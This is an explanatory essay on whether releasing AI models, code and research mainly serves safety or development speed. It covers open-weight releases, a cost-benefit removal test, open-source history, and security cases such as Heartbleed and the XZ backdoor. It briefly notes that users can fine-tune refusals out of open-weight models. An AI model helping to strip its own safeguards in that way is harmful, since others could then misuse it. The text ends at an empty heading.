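# Do open publication and open-source release mainly serve safety or development speed?

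## What is released, and what it means to serve safety or speed

AI developers regularly give away part of what they make. Some publish papers on their methods, some post code, and some put a finished model online for anyone to download. People loosely call all of this openness. Its supporters argue that outsiders will find the dangers in a system and help to fix them, and that outsiders will improve the technology faster than one company could alone. Both can be true of the same release, so it matters whether openness mainly serves safety or speed. The answer depends on what the developer has released, which danger and which sort of speed people mean, and whether they are asking about motives or results.

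### What a developer can make public

The model behind a modern chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn a question into an answer. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. A developer can publish the findings, the code, the weights or the training data, in any combination.

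AI developers can release findings, code, model weights or training data, and publishing findings is the oldest of these practices. Open publication means making research findings, methods and results public, with or without code or a model. Google engineers did this with the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, treats it as a leading example of the field's culture of sharing. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and redistribute under its licence. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change how it behaves. Training data matters most to someone who wants to rebuild the model from scratch or trace the source of one of its behaviours.

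The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and published in February 2026, ranks the options from least to most open. Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all, is the least open. Next are models that people can use only through the developer's own application or a programming interface, some of which customers can also fine-tune on the developer's computers. A model is usually called closed if outsiders can use it only through its developer's service. Models that anyone can download are more open than all of these.

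Downloadable models differ in what is released with them. An open-weight model comes with its weights but usually without its training data. For example, the French company Mistral posted the weights of Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, on 29 October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model uses 52 billion of its trillion parameters for each task, and that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. A company or a university department could run that version, but few hobbyists could. For the previous model in the series, the European Open Source AI Index's entry on *Mistral Large 3* records public weights but no information about the data used for the main training or the fine-tuning.

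The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines an open-source AI model as one released with its weights, its training code and enough information about its data for others to study and rebuild it. A developer may withhold data it cannot share if it describes that data well enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". Users must also be free to use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Meta calls its Llama models open source, but they do not meet the definition's requirements for either data or licensing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that Llama 3.2's terms bar any company with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model unless Meta agrees.

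K2 Horizon is a current attempt at the fuller kind of release. MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, launched this family of six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, on 3 September 2026, and announced weights, code, training data and methodology for each. But a release that its makers call fully open can still arrive in stages. The model card for MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF* lists the training data and recipe as released, while in the card for *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, MBZUAI promises to release the data and training code.

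### Four aims that go by the name of safety

Preventing misuse means stopping people from using a model to do harm, such as writing malicious software or designing a pathogen. Developers rely on safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and account bans. Open weights make misuse harder to prevent. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, explains that a developer who releases weights can no longer see who uses the model or for what, and that users can fine-tune the refusals away. The developer also cannot recall the weights once they are released.

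A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for. It may give false or biased answers or, in extreme cases, act against the wishes of the people running it. Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the task of getting advanced AI to do what its designers intend. Openness helps more here, because outside researchers can examine the model directly. Ai2, the American research institute that makes the Olmo models, argues in *Who gets to understand AI* that these researchers need the data, the code and snapshots from training to test a developer's safety claims, which is more than an open-weight release gives them. Openness can also cause accidents. Tse and colleagues note that a user who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training without noticing, and that a flaw in a popular model passes into every product built on it, where the developer cannot force a fix.

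Securing software is a separate task, in which the AI model is a tool for protecting ordinary computer systems against attack. A defender can run an open-weight model privately to look for holes in its own code, and an attacker can do the same with someone else's code. *A Different Approach to AI Safety (2025)*, the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University organised with Mozilla, treats the dispute over open models as a continuation of the decades-old argument about publishing security tools that help both attackers and defenders.

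Some people also include the political aim of preventing a few companies or governments from using AI to control everyone else. Bostrom uses "the political problem" for the wider task of getting those whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. Preventing concentrated power conflicts directly with preventing misuse, because the obvious way to prevent misuse is to limit dangerous capabilities to a few people or organizations. No one can therefore check a claim that openness is "good for safety" until the person making it specifies which aim they mean and how much harm to the other aims they would accept in exchange.

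### Three kinds of speed

Openness might speed up development in two ways. It might advance the frontier, the set of most capable models at a given time, so that some new ability arrives in 2027 instead of 2028. Or it might help followers catch up, even if the frontier does not move. The lag between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one measures how far behind open models are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at under a year. A Hugging Face report from autumn 2026, as listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page, put it at two to five months, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

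The last kind of speed is faster adoption, in which more people and firms use existing AI capabilities, whether or not anyone's best model improves. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports Mozilla figures showing that open models account for 20% of usage, measured by the volume of text processed, but only 4% of revenue. Much of the gain evidently goes to users who pay less.

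Bostrom argues that opening up existing work has a fairly predictable effect on its spread, because more people can apply it at little extra cost. The effect on new research is harder to predict. Researchers who share results duplicate less of each other's work, but a firm that cannot keep an invention to itself has less reason to pay for the next one. A general rule of openness could therefore speed up the use of current models while delaying new ones. Bostrom also separates the pace of development from the closeness of the race, because a leader with rivals right behind it cannot stop to fix a safety problem without giving up the lead.

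The two lists overlap. When followers catch up faster, their development has sped up, but power has also become less concentrated, which some people count as a safety gain. Much of the disagreement over what openness "mainly" does comes from how people classify this effect. Someone who doesn't count the spread of power as safety will more often conclude that openness serves speed than someone who does, even if the two agree on every observation.

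### Purpose, effect and justification

"Mainly serves" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the releaser's purpose, the release's effect, or the defensible justification for the release. These can differ, as they do for Mistral Large 4.

Open releases typically serve several purposes at once. Mistral's announcement carries the slogan "Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders" and also promotes the model as a means to "sovereign AI" that customers can run and control themselves. Coding help, cyber defence and independence from foreign suppliers are all selling points. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models (2024)*, the proceedings of an earlier meeting in the same series, notes that people disagree about the primary goal of openness and that the motives are not mutually exclusive. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI (2026)* describes the choice between open and closed as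 often a strategic calculation, shaped partly by business models and regulatory pressure. Stated reasons can vary even within one organisation. The preamble to the Open Source Initiative's AI definition lists the benefits as autonomy, transparency, reuse and collaborative improvement, without mentioning safety, but its summary page, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, has the heading "Transparency & Safety".

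A release's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Large 4 scored 79% on CyberGym-E2E, which measures how well a model finds, triggers and repairs real bugs in open-source programs, but Stanciuc's figures also show MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 79% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 76%. To the extent that defenders could already download one of those models, the release added little to their abilities. The same reasoning applies to harm, where "marginal risk" means the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Whatever the slogan, if most people who download Large 4 use it to write ordinary software more cheaply, its main effect will be faster adoption.

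An argument for releasing a model can be sound even if it motivated nobody. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that open weights let companies build cyber defences without fearing that the supplier will suddenly withdraw the model. This is true of any weights a company has stored on its own machines, and would be true even if Mistral had released the model purely to win customers. It does not settle the matter, because an attacker's copy is just as permanent. Still, one can consistently hold that Mistral released Large 4 mainly to compete, that the release mainly spread cheap coding help, and that the best argument for it is a safety argument, though each of these claims needs its own evidence.

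### The removal test

Purpose is the hardest of the three to establish, since nearly every releaser mentions both safety and progress. A useful test is whether the release would still happen if its safety benefit vanished and everything else stayed the same, and likewise for its speed benefit. A benefit is a primary rationale if the release would not have happened without it, and a by-product if the release would have happened anyway.

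Imagine a laboratory called Tarn that has finished a model and is deciding whether to publish the weights. Let S be the value Tarn places on the safety benefit, D the value it places on faster development, and O the value of everything else it gains. A realistic example of O, from Bostrom, is that openness helps with hiring because talented researchers like to show off their work. Let C be the total weight Tarn gives to the drawbacks, including lost sales and possible misuse. Tarn publishes if S + D + O is greater than C. Safety is a primary rationale if Tarn publishes and D + O alone would not exceed C. Likewise, speed is a primary rationale if Tarn publishes and S + O alone would not exceed C. Here are the results for five versions of Tarn, with C fixed at 10.

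| S | D | O | Publishes without S? | Publishes without D? | Publishes without either? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 2 | Yes (11) | No (5) | No (2) | Speed is primary, safety a by-product |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | No (5) | Yes (11) | No (2) | Safety is primary, speed a by-product |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | No (8) | No (7) | No (2) | Both are needed |
| 9 | 10 | 2 | Yes (12) | Yes (11) | No (2) | Either would suffice |
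| 3 | 4 | 11 | Yes (15) | Yes (14) | Yes (11) | Neither matters to the decision |

When a release needs both the safety reason and the speed reason, both are primary, and there is no good answer to which one it mainly serves. In that row, Tarn values speed slightly more than safety, 6 against 5, but the release depends equally on both.

The test is harder to apply when either reason would be enough on its own. Tarn would still publish if only one of safety and speed were removed. Applied mechanically, the test makes both reasons by-products, which cannot be right, because Tarn would have kept the model closed if it had cared about neither. The extra column therefore shows what happens when both reasons are removed together. This distinguishes Tarn from the laboratory in the last row, which publishes to help with hiring and would do so even if openness improved neither safety nor speed.

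Real laboratories do not keep such accounts, and the sums depend on removing one benefit without changing the other, which is not always possible. If outsiders test a model mainly because they are building products on it, a model that is useless to builders will also attract few testers, so removing D also removes some of S.

The test must also compare publication with a realistic alternative. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper on the risks and benefits of release, discusses ways of sharing a model short of open-sourcing it. Suppose Tarn could share its weights with fifty vetted research teams, with a downside of 1 point, and get about seven-ninths of the safety benefit but none of the speed or hiring benefits. The Tarn in the second row, which cares most about safety, would gain 4 points by publishing (14 minus 10) and 6 by vetted sharing (7 minus 1), so it would not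 publish. The speed-minded Tarn in the first row would also gain 4 by publishing but only a little over 1 by vetted sharing, so it would publish. A developer who gives safety as the reason for a public release therefore has to explain what safety benefit it adds beyond sharing with a few dozen vetted teams.

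## Why programmers and companies opened their software

Programmers gave away source code, the text that people write and edit to make a program, long before anyone could download a model's weights. The founders of the movement that formed around this practice explained their reasons at length, so open-source software is a good case for the removal test.

### Stallman and the freedom to share

While working at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab in the early 1980s, Richard Stallman objected to the agreements and licences that stopped programmers from sharing code. He resigned to write GNU, a free replacement for Unix, a widely used operating system (the software that runs a computer's other programs). In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) argued that the Golden Rule morally required him to share any program he liked with other people who liked it, and that companies that forbade this were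 dividing users from one another. "Free" meant that anyone had permission to change GNU and pass it on, and that no distributor could stop the next person from doing the same.

Stallman expected practical gains. Programmers would no longer have to rewrite the same system software, and could put that effort into "advancing the state of the art". A user who needed a change could make it, or hire anyone to make it, without depending on the company that held the source code. But he conceded that programming would probably pay less under his system, and denied that this counted against it. Faster development looks like a by-product, since he would apparently have wanted free software even if it had made nobody more productive. He did not argue that free software would help defend against attackers.

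### Raymond and the bazaar

By the mid-1990s several thousand part-time volunteers were working on Linux, another free system modelled on Unix. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, took contributions from anyone and in the early days sometimes published more than one new version a day. This surprised Eric Raymond, an early GNU contributor, who had assumed that large programs needed a small expert team working in private. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) called the private style the cathedral and the Linux style the bazaar. He tried the bazaar style on his own program, fetchmail, which collects a user's email from a remote server. He released a version at least every ten days, added everyone who wrote to him about fetchmail to a list of testers, and consulted them about the design. The list grew to nearly 300 people. Many sent fixes with their bug reports, and one user, Harry Hochheiser,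 supplied the idea that let Raymond remove the clumsiest parts of the code.

Raymond's fetchmail trial proves less than he claimed, because it involved one program with an enthusiastic leader and nobody wrote a closed version for comparison. His case for open source was clearly practical, though. He wrote that neither he nor Torvalds thought it wrong to keep software private, but that open source would win because volunteers would put in more hours of skilled work than any company could match.

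Only one of the 19 lessons in Eric Raymond's "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" concerns security. Some users had asked him to encrypt the passwords stored by fetchmail, his email program. He refused because anyone who could read the password file could also run fetchmail as its owner or extract the decoding routine from the program. This lesson is about design and gives no reason to publish code. His best-known line, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", is about bugs in general, and the claim that it holds for security flaws needs separate evidence.

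### Netscape and a name that business would accept

On 22 January 1998 Netscape announced that it would publish the source code for the next version of Communicator, its web browser suite. According to the press release, reprinted in *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008), Netscape wanted thousands of outside programmers to speed up the browser's development. It also wanted to reach more people with a free browser, because they would then visit its website and their employers might buy its business software. Giving the browser away had also become cheap, because sales of the browser on its own had fallen from about 45% of Netscape's revenue in the last quarter of 1996 to about 13% a year later.

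Mozilla's *Open Source FAQ* (1998) gives the same two reasons, better software and wider distribution. Security comes up in the FAQ only because government regulations kept Netscape from publishing its cryptographic code.

Neither document mentions Microsoft. Yet Raymond, who helped Netscape plan the release and write the licence, said in 2000 that the original goal had been to stop Microsoft from monopolising the browser market. A company can evidently leave a main reason out of its own announcement. The promised gain in development speed was also delayed. Raymond reported that the project had not attracted the massive outside effort its founders hoped for, partly because for over a year building the program required a licence for another company's proprietary library. The project took more than two years to produce a browser fit for everyday use.

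A few free-software advocates met in Palo Alto in early February 1998 to decide how to use the attention that Netscape had attracted. They settled on the term "open source", which Christine Peterson had coined that week. According to the Open Source Initiative's own history (2006), they wanted to build on the "pragmatic, business-case grounds" that had moved Netscape, and to separate their approach from the more political "free software". In an announcement that November, reprinted in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* (2007), Raymond described a campaign based on "reliability, cost, and strategic business risk".

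Security did draw some of the founders to open source. Peterson ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI, which in late 1997 was holding weekly meetings about computer security. In *How I coined the term 'open source'*, Peterson (2018) writes that her group had picked out free software as a promising way to make programs more secure and reliable, and was looking for ways to promote it. But she wanted a new name because newcomers kept thinking that "free" was about price, and she wanted the idea to spread to business. Raymond commented under her article that he had seen the whole effort as a marketing campaign, but had said little about this because programmers disliked the word "marketing".

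### How shared development gains speed

Much of the gain comes from reuse. When Raymond wanted a better mail program, he looked through nine existing ones and settled on Carl Harris's popclient, which became fetchmail. Torvalds started from the code and ideas of Minix, a small teaching system, and replaced them as Linux grew. Raymond thought that a crowd could test and improve a program but could hardly start one, because volunteers need something that already runs. If he was right, openness speeds up the improvement of existing programs more reliably than the creation of new ones.

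Debugging also goes faster when many people do it at once. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance this week of running into a particular fault and recognising its cause. With ten testers working independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 10%. With 300, it is about 95%. Testers who have the source code can also point to the faulty line, while other users can only describe the crash. But this calculation includes only people who are using the program or reading its code.

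A maintainer, who looks after the official version, then has to combine all these fixes. A contributor copies the source code, changes it and sends the change as a patch, a short file listing the lines to remove and add. The maintainer reads and tests the patch, then rejects it, asks for changes or merges it. Users get the merged fix in the next release, and other contributors build on that version. Raymond sent his first patches for popclient to Harris on 25 June 1996, found that Harris had lost interest in the program, and soon took over as maintainer.

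This arrangement gets around a problem described by the software engineer Fred Brooks. He had warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because a group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, or 4,950 pairs for 100 people. Raymond replied that an open project typically has a core of one to three developers, and that everyone else sends work to the core without having to coordinate with one another. With a core of three and 97 outsiders who each deal with one core member, there are only 100 links, but the few people in the core have to read everything.

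It would also give those people a lot of power if contributors could not leave. But an open-source licence lets anyone copy the whole program and develop it under new management, which is called forking. A maintainer who turns down good patches or lets the project stagnate risks losing contributors to a fork. The threat alone may be enough, since forking also makes extra work for the people who leave, who must either keep importing improvements from the original or do without them.

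### What contributors want

The people who write the code may have different reasons from the founders. In *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects on the hosting site SourceForge in 2001 and 2002. About a third of those they contacted took part. Each could choose up to three reasons for contributing, and the table shows the percentage who chose each of the more common ones.

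| Reason for contributing | All | Volunteers | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code is intellectually stimulating to write | 44.9 | 46.1 | 43.1 |
| To improve programming skills | 41.3 | 45.8 | 33.2 |
| Needs the software for work | 33.8 | 19.3 | 55.7 |
| Believes source code should be open | 33.1 | 34.8 | 30.6 |
| Needs the software outside work | 29.7 | 37.0 | 18.9 |
| Feels obliged to give something back | 28.6 | 29.6 | 26.9 |
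| To enhance professional status | 17.5 | 13.9 | 22.8 |

About 40% of the sample counted as paid, meaning they received money for the work or did it on the job with their supervisor's knowledge. Across both kinds of need, 58.7% contributed because they wanted to use the program.

The list included neither security nor faster progress for the field, so nobody could choose either. Most of these people were solving a problem of their own or enjoying themselves. In the Tarn example's terms, their reasons belong mostly under O, the value of everything other than safety and speed.

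The Linux Foundation (2020), an industry body that supports many open-source projects, later ran a survey with Harvard researchers that did ask about security. The nearly 1,200 respondents spent an average of 2.27% of their contribution time on security and had little wish to spend more. Their top three motives were adding a feature or fix they needed, the enjoyment of learning, and creative or enjoyable work. The organisers were trying to improve open-source security, so a low figure helped their case. Respondents may also have left out careful everyday coding, or routine bug fixes that happened to close a security hole. But even if the true share were several times higher, security would still take up only a small part of contributors' time.

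### What the shared code is worth

Harvard Business School researchers Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of this work in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024). They used one dataset of open-source code inside companies' products and another of code on companies' websites (The Decoder, *Study open source and nearly 3000 developers are the digital foundation*). Based on the cost of programming labour, they estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, it would cost $8.8 trillion. They concluded that without open source, firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now (quoted in Willison, 2025).

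The larger figure is about 2,000 times the smaller one because it counts the same code again for each company that uses it. If open source disappeared, however, few companies would write their own operating system when they could buy one, and some would do without. Wladawsky-Berger (2024), in *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software*, reports that the estimate ranges from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion depending on its assumptions. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that a method based on lines of code leaves out maintenance and non-technical work. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, calls the study "fundamentally flawed" and points out that the Linux Foundation sponsored it.

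The smaller figure is easier to defend, though it also omits maintenance. Together, the two figures illustrate the saving Stallman had in mind, where somebody writes the code once and thousands of others don't have to. That saving speeds up the adoption of existing software, but neither figure measures how quickly anyone invents something new or how secure the code is. The work is also less of a crowd effort than Raymond's bazaar suggests, since Wladawsky-Berger reports that about 3,000 programmers produced over 93% of the value on either measure.

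### Why firms pay for code their rivals can use

A company that pays programmers to improve open-source software also improves its rivals' software, but it can still save money. Suppose five firms each need a web server program that costs $10 million to write. If they share the work, each pays $2 million plus coordination costs, and none loses an advantage so long as customers choose between them on other grounds. Stallman made much the same case in 1985, telling companies that they could share the cost of an operating system and compete in other areas. He admitted that the idea would not appeal to a company that sold operating systems.

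Firms therefore have most reason to open software that they use but do not sell, or that, like Netscape's browser, no longer earns much. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) lists other benefits: a free program can attract buyers for related products, its users may later become paying customers, and outside developers take on some of the cost.

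A firm could still contribute nothing and let the other four pay. One reason to contribute is to reduce maintenance. A firm that changes an open-source program and keeps the change to itself has a private fork, and must fit its change into each new official version. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey from November 2025, with 567 responses, in which organisations kept an average of 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each of them per release. Once the maintainers merge a change into the official version, the firm can share the work of maintaining it with everyone else.

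Organisations answering a survey about open source, whose sponsors included Intel and Toyota, estimated that contributing brought in 2.5 times what it cost. The respondents probably favour open source, and the sponsors may too, so the estimate is better evidence of what firms believe than of what they earn. The reported benefits included improved security, higher-quality code and faster development. But 37% cited security or compliance requirements as a reason to keep a private fork instead of sharing their changes.

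### Which reasons the founders needed

Almost all of these decisions would have been the same without security as a motive. Stallman would still have written GNU, and Raymond would still have recommended the bazaar. Netscape released its source without the security code, and it had announced its plans before Peterson proposed the name "open source". Her own group might have lost interest without the security motive, but it was promoting other people's software and released none itself. Without the hope of faster development, Netscape would have had a much weaker case for releasing its code, although it might have done so anyway to hold off Microsoft.

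The people who made open source respectable in business, then, were pursuing speed far more than security. GNU, the oldest of these projects, was started for neither reason. Stallman wanted to free users from dependence on whoever owned the code, which can reasonably be called a safety goal if safety includes preventing concentrated power.

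## Whether open code is more secure

Most people who opened their software did so for reasons other than security. Cryptographers, who design the ciphers that keep messages secret, had adopted openness for security long before, so their field is a good place to look for the strongest form of the argument.

### Public designs and secret keys

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to assume that the enemy already knows how their cipher works. Spies steal manuals and soldiers capture machines, and an army can't invent a new cipher each time, so it should rely on the key, a short secret that it can replace in minutes. Kerckhoffs's principle only requires designers to plan for exposure. Modern cryptographers go further and publish their designs so that rivals can try to break them before anyone relies on them.

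The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned this habit into a public contest in 1997 by inviting proposals for a new standard cipher. The contest drew fifteen designs. Cryptographers found an attack on one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the 1998 conference where its designers presented it. They published attacks on the stronger entries for two more years before NIST chose the Belgian design Rijndael, now the Advanced Encryption Standard.

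NIST later began a similar search for digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. A digital signature proves who sent a message. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced an attack on one candidate, HAWK, which had come through two years of expert review. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find a way of halving HAWK's key strength. Key strength is an exponent, so if breaking a key used to take 2^128 steps, it now takes 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

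The attack exploits a previously unnoticed symmetry in the lattice, the regular grid of points that HAWK's security depends on. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) reports that the attack recovered a key for HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge to attackers, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The French article *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse* reports that the developers then withdrew HAWK from the competition.

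No product in use relied on HAWK, so the attack did not harm the public, though the designers lost a candidate. Experts missed the symmetry for two years, which is arguably a failure of open review. But a secret HAWK would have had the same symmetry, and its owners might have learned of it only after someone had forged their signatures. People were safe because NIST lets everyone attack a design before standardising it.

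That order of events does not help with cryptography already in use, because moving the whole internet to new ciphers takes years and attackers can read the published research in the meantime. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found the weaknesses in internet cryptography that prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. NIST's new quantum-resistant standards were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). Claude has also found a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics underlying two of those standards, though The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes it as far from practical. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*, reports that NIST is considering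 retiring older cryptography sooner.

Under the removal test, safety is the main reason for these contests. They delay a new standard by years, and NIST would have little reason to hold them if public attacks did not make ciphers stronger.

Kerckhoffs's principle fits ordinary programs less well than it fits ciphers. A cipher's owner can publish everything except the key, and can replace the key. Publishing a program's code also publishes its mistakes, which nobody can fix without first finding them. The principle alone therefore does not show that open-source software is more secure.

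### What the many-eyes argument assumes

The argument that open code is more secure is that its faults are found and fixed sooner when many people can read it. For this to protect anyone from a security flaw, people skilled enough to recognise the flaw have to look at the code and report the flaw instead of selling or using it. Someone then has to repair it, and users have to install the repaired version.

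A failure at any step leaves users exposed. If each step had an 80% chance of happening in time, all five would happen only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If four were certain and repair had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be 10%, no matter how many more people read the code. Publishing source code lets outsiders inspect it and write repairs, but it does not make them look, train them, or install the repairs on users' computers.

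Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, is the usual counterexample to the claim that open code is more secure. OpenSSL is an open-source library that a large share of websites use to encrypt traffic. It lets a computer check that a connection is still open by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private key. The flaw entered a public release in March 2012 and was not fixed until 7 April 2014.

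During those two years, few qualified people were reading the code. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, and open-source contributors generally have little interest in security work. But a member of the core team had reviewed the new code before accepting it and missed the error, so a lack of readers was not the only problem. Reporting and repair went well once skilled people did look. Neel Mehta at Google and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found and reported the flaw, and the fix took only a few lines.

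Installing the fix for Heartbleed went less well. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) reports from web scans that about 11% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were still vulnerable two days after the flaw was announced, and about 3% almost two months later. Attackers had begun trying to exploit it within a day of the announcement.

Heartbleed showed that important public code does not automatically get careful readers, but it does not show that closed code gets them. In November of the same year, Microsoft had to fix a critical flaw in Schannel, its closed counterpart to OpenSSL. After Heartbleed, large technology companies also set up a fund through the Linux Foundation, which gave OpenSSL money to hire people to review its code.

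### The XZ backdoor

In the XZ case, the attacker was one of the maintainers. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin, who maintained it alone and unpaid, had little time for it. He received complaints about the slow pace and pressure to share control, sent from several accounts that may have belonged to whoever was behind Jia Tan. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version containing a backdoor. On many Linux servers, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in remotely.

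Public access to the source code did not expose the backdoor in XZ. The attackers had disguised its main part as test data and put the script that activated it only in the release package, not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing something else, noticed that his SSH logins were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the release. Linux distributors went back to older versions within days.

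Slow updating protected most people from the XZ backdoor. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run, so the users at risk were those who had updated fastest. Installing every new version immediately, which would have helped against Heartbleed, would have exposed more people to the backdoor.

Public code did help Freund once he was suspicious, because he could follow the delay through several programs written by different people. In 2020, attackers inserted a backdoor into Orion, a closed network-management product from SolarWinds. Thousands of customers installed it, and nine months passed between the first infected updates and the public discovery. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they show that closed development does not keep this kind of attacker out. Jia Tan got in because XZ accepted help from strangers. A project can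 refuse such help and still publish its source, as the makers of SQLite, a popular database program, do.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Attackers can read public code too, so publishing it might help them as much as it helps defenders. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that under standard assumptions it helps both equally. He started from models that engineers use to predict how testing makes software more reliable.

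A large program has many faults, and some turn up far more often than others. If testing finds fault i at a rate of E_i per hour, the chance that the fault is still hidden after t hours is e^(−E_i·t), so testers tend to find the common faults first. If developers remove each fault as soon as someone finds it, the combined rate of the remaining faults is the chance that one more hour of work, by a tester or an attacker, will turn up another. Over a long period of testing, this chance falls to roughly K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code, so after ten times as much testing the next fault takes about ten times as long to find.

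Suppose that hiding the source makes every fault λ times harder to find. This slows an attacker down by a factor of λ. But if the defenders also tested without the source, their t hours of testing did only as much good as t/λ hours with it. They therefore left more faults in the program, just enough to cancel the attacker's slowdown.

Here is an example with K = 1, λ = 5 and 10,000 hours of testing.

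| | Open program | Closed program |
|---|---|---|
| Hours defenders spend testing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Worth, in hours of testing with the source | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Time to find the next fault with the source | 10,000 hours | 2,000 hours |
| Time for an attacker to find it | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

The attacker of the closed program has an easier target and worse tools, and ends up where the attacker of the open one does.

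Anderson argued that a software company gains little from keeping its source secret, even though its own staff can test with it, because paid insiders do only a small part of the testing. If staff did all the testing, spending 10,000 hours with the source, an attacker without it would need 50,000 hours at λ = 5. But if outside users then test for a million hours without the source, their work is equivalent to 200,000 hours with it. That brings the total to 210,000 hours, and an attacker needs five times that, or 1.05 million. If everyone had the source, the attacker would need 1.01 million hours, so secrecy adds only 4% to the attacker's work.

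### When the symmetry fails

In a later restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson compared his result to theorems proving that different auction designs raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Those theorems are useful mainly because they identify the conditions that matter. His result assumes that a program has enough faults for statistics to work, that the faults are independent, that people come across them at random, and that developers fix them immediately.

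Developers often don't fix a fault when it is first reported. IBM used to fix faults in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time a customer reported them, according to a study that Anderson cites. He also noted that most attacks on networks used flaws for which a patch already existed. Delay in installing patches is a particular problem for open source, because the patch itself shows an attacker what was wrong. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that if a program has a vast number of unrelated faults, fixing one barely makes it harder to break into, but announcing the fix makes every unpatched copy easy to break into. Publishing and repairing the fault could then do more harm than good.

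Faults may also resemble one another. For about 20 years, banks had protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design few outsiders had studied. This obscurity had kept a family of similar flaws in place, so after researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the processors became largely ineffective.

In Anderson's most worrying example, a program has a million faults, each so rare that it would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs only one, and can expect to find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will find about a thousand faults, and has only about a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker will use. The attacker has this advantage whether the code is open or closed.

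Openness might also change K, the starting quality of the code, because people may write more carefully when they expect others to read their work. Anderson noted that Windows and Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had 10 to 20 times as many users. All else being equal, that much more use should have made Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable. He guessed that better code or more effective testing had made up the difference for Linux, but attackers may also have had more reason to search Windows for flaws.

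### What the comparisons found

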